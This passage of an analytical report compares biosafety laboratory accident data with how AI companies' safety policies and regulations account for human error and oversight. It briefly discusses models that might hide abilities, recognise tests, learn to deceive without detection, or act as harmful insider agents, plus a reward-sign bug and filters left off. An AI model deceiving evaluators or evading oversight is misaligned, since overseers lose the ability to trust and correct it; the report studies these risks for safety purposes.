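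The difference could also come from the individual workers. Casagrande (2019), in *Federal Funding for Biosafety Research Is Critically Needed*, suggests that 20 per cent of laboratory workers may cause 80 per cent of accidents, and that retraining them or barring them from the most dangerous work would cut the risk of a serious accident by 80 per cent. He says nobody has tested this. Accident records alone would be a poor test, because chance also concentrates accidents. If 100 equally careful workers had 20 accidents a year, about 18 workers would account for all of them, and barring those 18 would not reduce the next year's risk. Counting volunteers' spills is a better test, because each volunteer performs enough manipulations to distinguish carelessness from bad luck.

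### From a spill to an outbreak

Most spills in a laboratory infect nobody. For a spilled drop of engineered influenza virus to start a pandemic, several more things have to happen:

1. The drop contains enough live virus to infect someone.
2. The virus gets past the safety cabinet, gloves and mask.
3. The worker's immunity, vaccination or drugs don't stop the infection.
4. The worker goes home while infectious, because nobody noticed the exposure or somebody failed to act on it.
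5. The worker infects at least one other person.
6. The chain of infections keeps growing instead of dying out.

American laboratories that handle the most closely regulated pathogens, called select agents, must report releases to the government. They reported 639 releases between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013). Eleven of these, or about one in 58, involved an infection. None of the eleven people died or infected anyone else. The share of all releases that involve an infection must be far lower, since laboratories can report only the releases they notice.

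Eleven infections without onward spread are weak evidence about step 5. At 95 per cent confidence, they are compatible with a chance of up to 24 per cent that an infected worker infects somebody else, and none of them involved a virus. SARS, a closer comparison for influenza, escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) lists one case each for Singapore and Taiwan, but 11 cases and 747 people exposed for Beijing.

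A worker's actions at step 4 can decide whether an accident stays small. Casagrande argues that if a pathogen spreads between people, the behaviour of those first exposed can determine whether an accident infects a handful of staff or millions of people. One precaution that Ritterson and Casagrande saw at a laboratory was a separate entrance at the local clinic for staff who might be infected. They found that few other laboratories knew about it.

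### Two-thirds, four-fifths or neither

*Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz, 2019) analysed two sets of American accident reports. Most came from laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL3), the second highest of four levels of containment.

| Reports | Incidents | Due to human error |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent programme, 2009 to 2015 | 749 | 594 (79.3%) |
| NIH, 2004 to 2017 | 128 | 86 (67.2%) |

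Some of these errors have simple remedies. Staff could move liquid between containers with a blunt plastic needle instead of a sharp one, and use a cart instead of carrying things by hand. Other errors are harder to anticipate. In one incident, a researcher closed a centrifuge lid on a wrench that somebody had left in the way. The wrench jumped and knocked over a plate, spilling about half its contents.

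Klotz thinks these reports provide enough data to quantify human error, contrary to what Gryphon said. They show which mistakes laboratories report most often, but to calculate error rates, Gryphon also needed to know how often staff used a needle or closed a centrifuge without incident. Only experiments like those of Kim and colleagues provide that information.

The NIH reports also described 11 infections. Laboratories confirmed that human error caused three of them. In the other eight cases, neither the infected worker nor the officials knew how the infection had happened. This is what one would expect if workers fail to notice about half of their spills.

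Blacksell and colleagues attributed 69.3 per cent of laboratory infections to procedural errors, which is the most quoted figure. Their data cover 309 infected people in 94 reports, not 309 incidents as Garbuglia and colleagues describe them. Half of these people (154) had *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning. One American outbreak among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones accounted for 109 people.

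Those *Salmonella* cases largely determine the percentage. Blacksell and colleagues attributed 150 of the 154 to procedural errors. For all other pathogens combined, the share is about 64 out of 155, or 41 per cent. The procedural-error category is also broad, covering suspected as well as proven breaches, poor training, use of the wrong equipment and sniffing a dish of bacteria. Needlestick injuries and spills have their own categories, although they too are usually caused by a person's slip. The 69.3 per cent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share due to human error, and it is weak evidence about laboratories that engineer viruses.

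Blacksell and colleagues also found 16 escapes of pathogens from containment. Ten had a procedural cause, one had an engineering cause and five had no stated cause. In the largest, a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant in 2019, and officials later linked 10,528 cases of brucellosis to it. The label "procedural error" reaches only the "named" level on the four-level scale. Explaining the Lanzhou escape would mean finding out who ordered the disinfectant, who checked the date and why nobody stopped production. The engineering case, a 2007 leak of foot-and-mouth virus from old, damaged drains at Pirbright in England, raises similar questions because people decide when to replace drains.

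Experienced staff still have accidents. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha et al., 2022) describes nine accidents that led to infections, most of them among highly educated people with years of experience. This is consistent with the finding that experienced volunteers make half as many errors. If experienced staff do three-quarters of the work at half the error rate of their less experienced colleagues, they will still have 60 per cent of the accidents.

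### Why accidents go unreported

Chatham House (2023) called the review by Blacksell and colleagues, which it helped produce, the most comprehensive to date. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, more than twice as many as the earlier review. The three extra years are unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the total probably depends heavily on where researchers look.

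Even the number of BSL4 laboratories, which have the highest level of containment, is uncertain. Garbuglia and colleagues cite counts of 43, 69 and 110. Nobody can calculate a worldwide accident rate because neither the number of accidents nor the number of laboratories is known.

Some laboratory accidents go unreported because nobody knows about them. A worker who catches influenza in the laboratory may reasonably assume that she caught it elsewhere, and during an epidemic her doctor would probably agree. Other accidents are known but not reported. Ritterson and Casagrande found that institutions were reluctant to share information because they feared how others would use it, and cite a series of newspaper articles about laboratory accidents as an example of such use. The institutions also lacked a standard definition of a reportable incident, and none wanted to look unsafe because it had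 reported more than others. Lists that researchers compile from published cases have the same gap because those cases depend partly on people reporting themselves, as Manheim and Lewis (2022) point out in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*.

Ritterson and Casagrande want laboratories to copy aviation's system for reporting errors. In 1974, TWA flight 514 crashed near Washington's Dulles airport and killed 92 people. Investigators discovered that a United Airlines flight had nearly crashed for the same reason a few weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the rest of the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration then created a system for reporting even minor mistakes and near misses without blame.

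By the mid-2010s, the airline accident rate had fallen to about a third of its early-1970s level. Aircraft, navigation and training all improved over the same period, so the reporting system can't explain the whole fall. But such a system is clearly useful in a case like flight 514, where one airline already had the information that the other's pilots needed.

Aviation's no-fault reporting system would be harder to copy in biology. A pilot who descends too low usually finds out, but a laboratory worker often doesn't notice a spill, and people can't report accidents they didn't notice, even if they are promised no blame. Laboratories would therefore also need routine checks, for example with a glowing tracer. Garbuglia and colleagues think the lack of penalties for failing to report is part of the problem. Such penalties are compatible with a no-fault system if the law punishes an institution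 for hiding an accident but not for having one.

### One infection in 500 years or in a million

Because data are missing, experts can disagree widely about the risks. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam created a form of H5N1 bird flu that spreads through the air between ferrets, considers the risk from such work negligible. Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, considers it far too high.

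American select agent laboratories reported 11 infections from 2004 to 2010, four of them in BSL3 laboratories. The programme covered an average of 292 laboratories over those seven years, or 2,044 laboratory-years. Klotz and his co-author Edward Sylvester, among others, divided 4 by 2,044 and got 0.002 infections per laboratory per year, or about one every 500 years.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier estimated a rate of less than one event in a million years for his own laboratory. The table breaks the difference into steps.

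| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|
| None of the infections involved a virus, so he counts "fewer than one" instead of four | 4 |
| His laboratory has 10 workers, and the average one had 34 | 3.4 |
| Airtight cabinets, protective clothing, training, experienced staff and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| All together | about 2,000 |

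The tenfold reduction in the middle is an assumption. Fouchier says nobody has exact figures for how well each measure works, and he considers ten a minimum. Ten may well be too low for the cabinets, which keep workers physically separate from the virus. But training and working in pairs depend on people, and Klotz points out that the laboratories in the NIH reports described similarly diligent training and still had infections.

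Counting "fewer than one" viral infection is also too optimistic, because at 95 per cent confidence, seeing none is compatible with an expected number of up to three. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets”*, prefer to count hours of work, because many people with permission to enter a laboratory spend little time there. Laboratories at one NIH institute had three known infections in 634,500 hours of BSL3 work, or about 1 per cent for every 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time year. Fouchier's figure, before he allows for any of his safety measures, is 1 in 70,000 per person per year.

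The fivefold reduction for drugs applies only if workers know they have been exposed. Fouchier argues that exposures are unlikely to go unnoticed because staff monitor the equipment electronically and by eye. Such monitoring should catch a failed fan, but it may miss a small tear in a glove. If workers noticed only 52 per cent of exposures, as with the spills in Kim and colleagues' experiment, a drug that is 80 per cent effective would reduce infections by a factor of 1.7 instead of 5. The figure for Rotterdam could be better or worse, since a spill inside an airtight cabinet is not an exposure.

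Unnoticed exposures matter even more for onward spread. Fouchier starts with a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infected worker passes the virus on. He divides this by 100 because vaccination and drugs reduce the amount of virus a person sheds, by another 100 because quarantine reduces the worker's contacts from about a hundred to at most one, and by 2 because the virus is adapted to ferrets. He estimates that an infection with onward spread would occur less than once every 33 billion years.

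Drugs and quarantine both fail if nobody knows about the exposure. Suppose that one exposed worker in ten doesn't notice it or hides it, and that all of Fouchier's other figures are correct, including the full reduction in shedding. Using the top of his range, the chance that an exposure serious enough to infect an untreated worker leads to onward spread is

Fouchier: 0.2 × 0.00003 = 0.000006

With one in ten unreported: (0.1 × 0.003) + (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.00003) = 0.0003

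The risk is about 50 times as high, and 98 per cent of it comes from the one worker in ten who didn't report. A rate of one infection with onward spread in 650 million years would still be negligible if the other figures were right. But as with the particle accelerator, the chance of a flaw in the argument is much greater than the calculated risk.

Klotz's assumptions err in the other direction. In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time* (2015), he assumes that an infection nobody detected or reported has reached the community, which is reasonable for staff who go home every evening. But he applies the average rate for BSL3 laboratories to Rotterdam, which makes no allowance for vaccines or airtight cabinets. Fouchier objects in his *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (2015) that Klotz doesn't justify how the numbers should reflect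 these measures. The criticism is fair, but Fouchier had no measurements to justify his own factor of ten.

The next table compares the estimates for ten laboratories working for ten years, assuming each is as safe as Fouchier says his is. Klotz puts the chance that an escape leads to a pandemic at about 15 per cent, based on other researchers' models. He also reworked Gryphon's figures into an absolute probability in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017).

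| Estimate | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Klotz | Escape into the community | 20% |
| Klotz | Pandemic | 3% |
| Klotz, using mostly Gryphon's numbers | Pandemic | 1 in 56,000 |
| Fouchier | Infected worker | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
| Fouchier | Infected worker who infects others | Less than 1 in 300 million |

Klotz's own estimate of the likelihood of a pandemic is about ten million times Fouchier's estimate of the likelihood of any onward spread. Much of that gap comes from assumptions about what staff do, some of which could be tested. Researchers could put a glowing tracer in the airtight cabinets and record how often it reached a worker's skin or clothes, and how often the worker noticed. They would need to observe many hours of work to measure a rare event, but even a rough measurement would be better than an assumed factor of ten.

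### Registers, certificates and inspectors

After Gryphon's assessment, the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended a national database of laboratory incidents and near misses. The White House guidance of January 2017 didn't address the recommendation. Canada has a national system for collecting reports of laboratory incidents and publishes an annual analysis of them. There is still no mandatory worldwide reporting system.

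The international standard ISO 35001 has covered biological risk management since 2019. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, it requires a laboratory to record every incident in an internal register, whether a person or a machine caused it. Under the standard, managers should also watch for weak signals, such as repeated small equipment faults, and review all procedures before a new pathogen arrives. Its suggested improvements include anonymous reporting of near misses. These measures could help in cases like that of the director who never heard about her laboratory's false alarms.

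Few laboratories have to follow it. Garbuglia and colleagues report that governments generally don't require certification before they license a laboratory, and that some European countries have no accredited body to carry out the audit. Laboratories must renew their licences every year in Canada and every three years in Australia, while Germany and England issue permanent ones. A permanent licence gives inspectors fewer chances to notice that a laboratory's practices have drifted since it opened.

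Garbuglia and colleagues propose an independent international body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect laboratory buildings, the work done in them and their maintenance budgets. It could compare laboratories in different countries, which no national inspector can do. It would also need to collect incident reports and hours worked in a standard form, because without both, nobody could tell whether certified laboratories have fewer accidents.

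## Do AI risk frameworks and company safety policies account for people and organisations?

Companies that train advanced AI have less for an outsider to examine than a biological laboratory, where an inspector can check the airflow, the incident register and the maintenance budget. Most of what the public knows about these companies' safety therefore comes from documents the companies write themselves. Researchers began asking how such organisations might fail before the companies published any of them.

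### Organisations in AI risk research

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) noted that human organisations deploy all AI systems. He argued that in dangerous applications the people and the software together must work as a high-reliability organisation, with habits like those researchers had observed on aircraft carriers.

One of Dietterich's examples was face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but they had 2,451 false alarms, so more than nine alarms in ten were wrong. A team with time to check every alarm could cope with that, but an American police officer with the same software in his body camera could not if he were facing someone he believed was armed. Dietterich concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation can't be reliable.

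He also wanted AI systems to monitor the people working with them for complacency, overconfidence and hubris, and to halt operations if they detected any of these. This idea is less convincing, because a team would soon find a way to switch off a system if nine in ten of its alarms were false.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrowed more from safety engineering. They separated the risks of an AI system itself from "operational risks", which come from the organisation that runs it, such as alarm fatigue, model theft and a lack of safety culture. They also listed conditions that make accidents more likely, including a safety team short of people or computing power, and incentives that reward only better performance. A manager could change all of these, so they count as "explained" on the four-level scale, although the paper does not quantify them.

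"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" includes a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own safety work. One question asks whether the proposed method depends heavily on expert supervision or human reliability. Researchers answer by ticking a box, which identifies the problem but does not address it.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, lists organisational risk as one of four main categories, alongside malicious use, an AI race and rogue AI. The same year, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed ten techniques from other industries in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, ranging from checklists to STPA, which maps who controls what and how each control action could be unsafe. None of the ten is a method of human reliability analysis, so a company that adopted them all could describe how its staff might make mistakes but would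 have no established way to estimate how often.

### Who can stop a release?

Company safety policies mostly rely on capability thresholds. Companies test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, and strengthen their safeguards if it can.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union.

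| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Who advises | Internal experts, other staff and usually some outsiders | A Safety Advisory Group that the leadership appoints |
| Who else has a say | The board and a separate trust must approve if the case relies heavily on rivals being risky too | The board can reverse a decision |
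| How staff report concerns | Anonymously or by name, to a choice of recipients | Through a general policy on raising concerns |
| Measures of staff error | None | Suggested studies of how people respond to warnings |
| Measures of safety culture | None | None |

OpenAI states that its safety group can't "filibuster", meaning that the leadership can decide without it. In Dietterich's description of a high-reliability organisation, anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations. That power suits an AI company better than a busy airport, where halting operations can be dangerous. If an engineer wrongly delays a new model by a week, customers keep using the old one, and the loss is mostly commercial unless the new model fixes a dangerous fault in the old one.

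The second signature Anthropic requires is useful to the extent that the officer can refuse to sign without losing their job. Suppose the chief executive and the officer would each approve one unsafe model in ten (an invented figure). If they judge independently, they would both approve one unsafe model in 100. If the officer tends to defer to the chief executive, THERP's rule for high dependence would fit, and they would both approve one in 18.

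Neither policy addresses how these few people might get a decision wrong. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations don't mention a chief executive who honestly misreads a test result, though they do cover dangerous insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", who deliberately get around the rules for using a powerful model.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. According to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, an internal body must approve a written safety case before any broad release. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the stronger protection against insiders, but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still reliant on internal judgement. On that evidence, the framework does little more than name Google DeepMind's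 decision-makers.

### Deadlines and rivals

Anthropic's testing schedule is an example of how deadlines affect safety work. Anthropic (2026) describes a 2024 review that found the company had completed a round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also concluded that testing every three months made teams put frequency ahead of thoroughness, so it extended the interval to six months.

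This treats time pressure at the "explained" level, because Anthropic identified a condition that led to worse tests and changed it. A sceptic might be reminded of the space shuttle's O-rings, since Anthropic missed its three-month deadline, decided that no harm had been done and then relaxed the deadline. If the deadline really was the problem, the slower tests should find dangerous abilities that rushed ones would have missed. Anthropic could check this by running both on the same model.

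Pressure from rivals has changed company safety policies more than any testing deadline has. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. In February 2026 the company moved to public goals on which it grades itself, and recommendations for the whole industry that it doesn't promise to follow alone. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained.

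Anthropic says that if a careful company stops development while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He pointed out that the company had always been free to revise those commitments.

OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. If every company kept to the last condition, none could undercut the others on safety, but each would need to know how good the others' safeguards really were.

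Both companies therefore identify competition as a cause of danger, but they use this mainly to decide when to relax a rule. A reliability analyst would also ask how competition affects the people running the tests. In HEART, a shortage of time can multiply the chance of error by up to 11, yet neither policy requires anyone to check how rushed the testers were.

Companies can also run out of time to revise their safety rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a top danger level, "Critical", and the company expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any model reached it. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because a model called Astra was approaching that level in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached it, in a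 post that still linked to the 2025 framework. OpenAI said that Astra required stronger safeguards, but it had to make its first decision about a model at this level while it was still revising the rules.

The 2025 framework also gave a lower priority to safety drills, in favour of continuously attacking and assessing the safeguards. These tests should find more weaknesses in a filter, but they are less likely than drills to reveal that an on-call engineer doesn't know who has the authority to shut a model down.

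### Eleven months without a filter

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a lapse in one of its safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters meant to catch help with biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic also downgraded the verdict it had published in February.

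Missing filters are a latent failure in Reason's sense, because they do no harm until somebody with bad intentions uses the unprotected channel. They can also matter more than the quality of the filter. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines":

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

where p is the probability of success, so 99 per cent is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three. Suppose a filter stops 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests, but somebody has left it off for 1 per cent of them. The share that gets through is

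(0.01 × 1) + (0.99 × 0.001) = 0.011

or 1.1 per cent, which is slightly less than two nines. Making the filter ten times better would reduce this only to 1.01 per cent, while halving the unprotected share would reduce it to 0.6 per cent. These numbers are invented, and contractors may be much less likely than the public to ask for a weapon. But a company that improves its filters without checking where they are switched on may be working on the smaller problem.

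Anthropic deserves credit for making the lapse public. Its policy requires it to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described and to discuss how they affect the level of risk, but not to explain why they happened. The right remedy depends on whether an engineer forgot a setting, a manager approved an exemption, or two teams each thought the other was responsible.

OpenAI does commit to finding the root cause of safety incidents. Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer it to look for several contributing causes.

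Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the source of the disclosure, also lists four limitations of its argument that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow, they might recognise tests more often than expected, and some bad behaviour might appear only in unusual contexts. All four concern the models, and none covers human error, such as a tester misreading a result. The report does include Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is the company's own AI model and hardly an independent reviewer of the risks it poses.

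OpenAI's framework includes an idea close to human reliability analysis. If a company relies on people to respond to an automated monitor's warnings about a model's behaviour, it could run studies to show that they understand the warnings and act before serious harm occurs. The studies would produce a human error probability, and repeating them with tired or busy staff would begin to show why people make errors. OpenAI presents such studies as an example of what it could do, not as a commitment.

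Its documents contain at least one harmless human error that everyone who checked the text missed. The *Frontier Governance Framework* promises incident response "27/7/365" instead of "24/7/365".

### What the EU and California ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) goes further than the companies' own policies. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code lists signs of one: leaders explain the safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions, incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and employees say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

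The code treats safety culture as "explained" because managers can change incentives and the freedom to challenge a decision. Its staff survey has a common weakness, since a company that questions its own staff may choose easy questions. OpenAI's framework, which serves as the public summary of its arrangements under the code, divides legal responsibility between two subsidiaries and doesn't mention a survey.

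California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, describe their internal governance and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and may not retaliate against those who do. The law requires companies to have governance practices but doesn't require them to examine how staff make mistakes, so its coverage of human error counts as "named" at most.

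Its definitions of a protected whistleblower and a reportable incident are narrow. The whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so a contractor who noticed a missing filter might not qualify. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or some other harm that has already happened, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Filters that were off for 11 months without hurting anyone would probably not count, although airlines learned to share this kind of near miss after TWA flight 514.

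### Reporting a concern and resigning over one

Anthropic has the more detailed reporting system of the two companies. Staff can report a possible breach of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate every report, protect the person who made it and update the board each quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These are sensible precautions against staff staying silent out of fear, as the laboratory technician did about her cough.

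In autumn 2026, two people left AI companies and criticised them publicly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but judged current models to be low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports (October 2026), OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

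Robinson's testimony is worth hearing because, as the person in charge of a safety report, he was well placed to know what happened while colleagues were writing it. But a single resignation is weak evidence about a company's culture. Suppose a company employs 100 people on safety, and that in a healthy culture each has a 2 per cent chance a year of leaving with public criticism. At least one will do so in 87 per cent of years. If an unhealthy culture raises each person's chance to 10 per cent, at least one such departure a year is almost certain. Someone who initially thought the two cultures equally likely should therefore raise her probability of an unhealthy one only from 50 to 54 per cent. Several departures in a year, or several people independently describing the same incident, would be much stronger evidence.

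The resignations also don't show whether the reporting channels failed. A person may leave because nobody answered their report, because the company investigated it and disagreed, or without having made one. Anthropic's formal channel is for breaches of the policy, and an employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak can't describe that as a breach. Coxon's public complaint was broader than a breach of the policy.

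Companies could publish better evidence than resignation letters, such as the number of concerns raised each year, the share that led to a change and the share of people who raised concerns and still worked there a year later. Outsiders could also ask the people who stayed. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols provide for discussions with employees, in which an assessor could learn things that testing the model couldn't reveal, such as that a team had skipped a test.

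### Borrowed engineering

Some researchers have applied the methods of older industries to AI. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, puts AI on a risk matrix, a grid of probability against severity. A well-run refinery routinely accepts, from any one source, at most very roughly a one-in-10,000 chance per year of a single death. For the probability of human extinction from AI, the engineer uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the question's wording.

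The essay acknowledges that the comparison isn't exact, because the survey figure covers a whole field and isn't a yearly rate. Spread evenly over fifty years, 5 per cent would be about one in 1,000 a year, which is still ten times the refinery's limit, for a far worse outcome. The essay also criticises the major AI companies because none had published a concrete estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains after their precautions. Anthropic has since begun publishing risk reports, but the main claims about misalignment in the August report use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which two readers could easily take to mean different numbers.

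The essay hardly discusses human error, but it distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on the road, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare that nobody notices until it is needed. This distinction applies to people as well as machines. If developers train a model to pass the tests that catch deception, they may teach it to deceive without getting caught, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. Similarly, a manager who punishes staff for admitting mistakes may teach them to hide their mistakes.

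STPA is designed to find such hidden problems. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius applied it to an existing safety argument for an AI agent that works inside the company that built it and might try to cause harm. He mapped the controllers, listed unsafe control actions and traced how some of them could come about. He found that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. The study shows that STPA can be used on AI, but it covered only one scenario and had no incident record for comparison, so it does not show that the method prevents accidents.

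STPA's question about feedback is also useful for the company policies. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report covers the situation up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report comes out, the latest full information available to outsiders may therefore be seven months old. Anthropic publishes separate analyses of significantly more capable models in between, but a lapse like the missing filters might not be reported until the next full report.

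In Australia, the human factors researchers Scott McLean, Paul Salmon and colleagues have studied artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could handle most intellectual tasks. Their review *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) found only 16 eligible papers, few of which modelled the risks formally. In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (2023), they imagined a general AI that manages a road network. They mapped how people and machines would exchange information, then identified 363 risks by asking what would go wrong if each link broke in turn. The method treats people as part of the system from the start, which most AI frameworks don't, but it doesn't give the probability of each risk, so a regulator wouldn't know which to address first.

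### If the danger is a superintelligence

A more basic objection to all this work concerns misaligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than people that pursues goals nobody intended. If that is the main danger, alarm fatigue and torn gloves may seem irrelevant, because such a system would defeat a well-rested operator as surely as a tired one. On this view, safety depends on the technical problem of giving the system the right goals.

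However, people carry out the training that produces those goals, and they make mistakes. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training an early language model to write text that people would rate highly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes how a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people rated lowest. The researchers had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop the process, as workers on Toyota's assembly lines can. The model was too weak to do any damage, but an ordinary coding error had given it the opposite of the intended goal.

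People also decide what to do with test results. In an invented example, a company's new system has a 10 per cent chance of having dangerous goals. If a test detects them, there is a 10 per cent chance that managers explain the result away and use the system regardless. The probability that the company uses a dangerous system is

0.1 × [m + (1 − m) × 0.1]

where m is the chance that the test misses the problem.

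| Chance that the test misses the problem | Company uses a dangerous system | If managers always heeded the test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% | 5% |
| 5% | 1.45% | 0.5% |

Perfectly careful managers would remove only a tenth of the risk with the poor test, so the objection is mostly right in that case, but they would remove about two-thirds of it with the good test. Human decisions therefore matter more as the technical tools improve, and a company that spent everything on better tests would eventually be limited by its willingness to act on the results.

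Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts more weight on such choices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or legally required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He has an obvious interest in believing that a careful company can make AI safe. The engineer writing for MIRI thinks that people probably couldn't contain a hostile superintelligence at all, and concludes that nobody should build one until humanity knows how to do so safely. The two disagree about whether to continue, but both think the outcome depends on what people decide.

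If tests can't detect dangerous goals and no safeguard can contain the system, operators' error rates hardly matter compared with the decision to start training and the pressures on whoever makes it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. By itself, a pause in releases doesn't limit what a company trains or uses internally, and according to Anthropic's own policy, misaligned AI is most likely to be a problem inside the major AI companies in the near term. Amodei's legislative proposals would go further by limiting how fast AI may improve itself and giving evaluators access like an employee's. Those evaluators could see whether managers act on worrying test results.

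## How reliable are people who supervise automated systems?

Managers can act on a worrying test result only if somebody notices it, and increasingly that person's job is to watch an automated system and catch its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 working AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), 74 per cent of which relied primarily on human evaluation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), every legal regime for such systems also relies on human oversight as a safeguard.

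A supervisor's value as a safeguard depends on the share of the machine's errors they catch. Catching nine in ten cuts the risk tenfold, while catching two in ten cuts it by only a fifth. Frameworks that rely on a supervisor rarely state the share they expect the supervisor to catch.

### What automation leaves for people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that designers automate industrial processes because they think operators are unreliable, then leave operators the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. These usually include taking over in an emergency, which requires more skill than usual from operators whose skills have declined because they have spent months watching instead of practising. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing,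 but an operator taking over in an emergency has no time for that.

Early automated plants could rely on operators who had once run them by hand. Bainbridge worried that later generations of operators wouldn't have the skills this gave them. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

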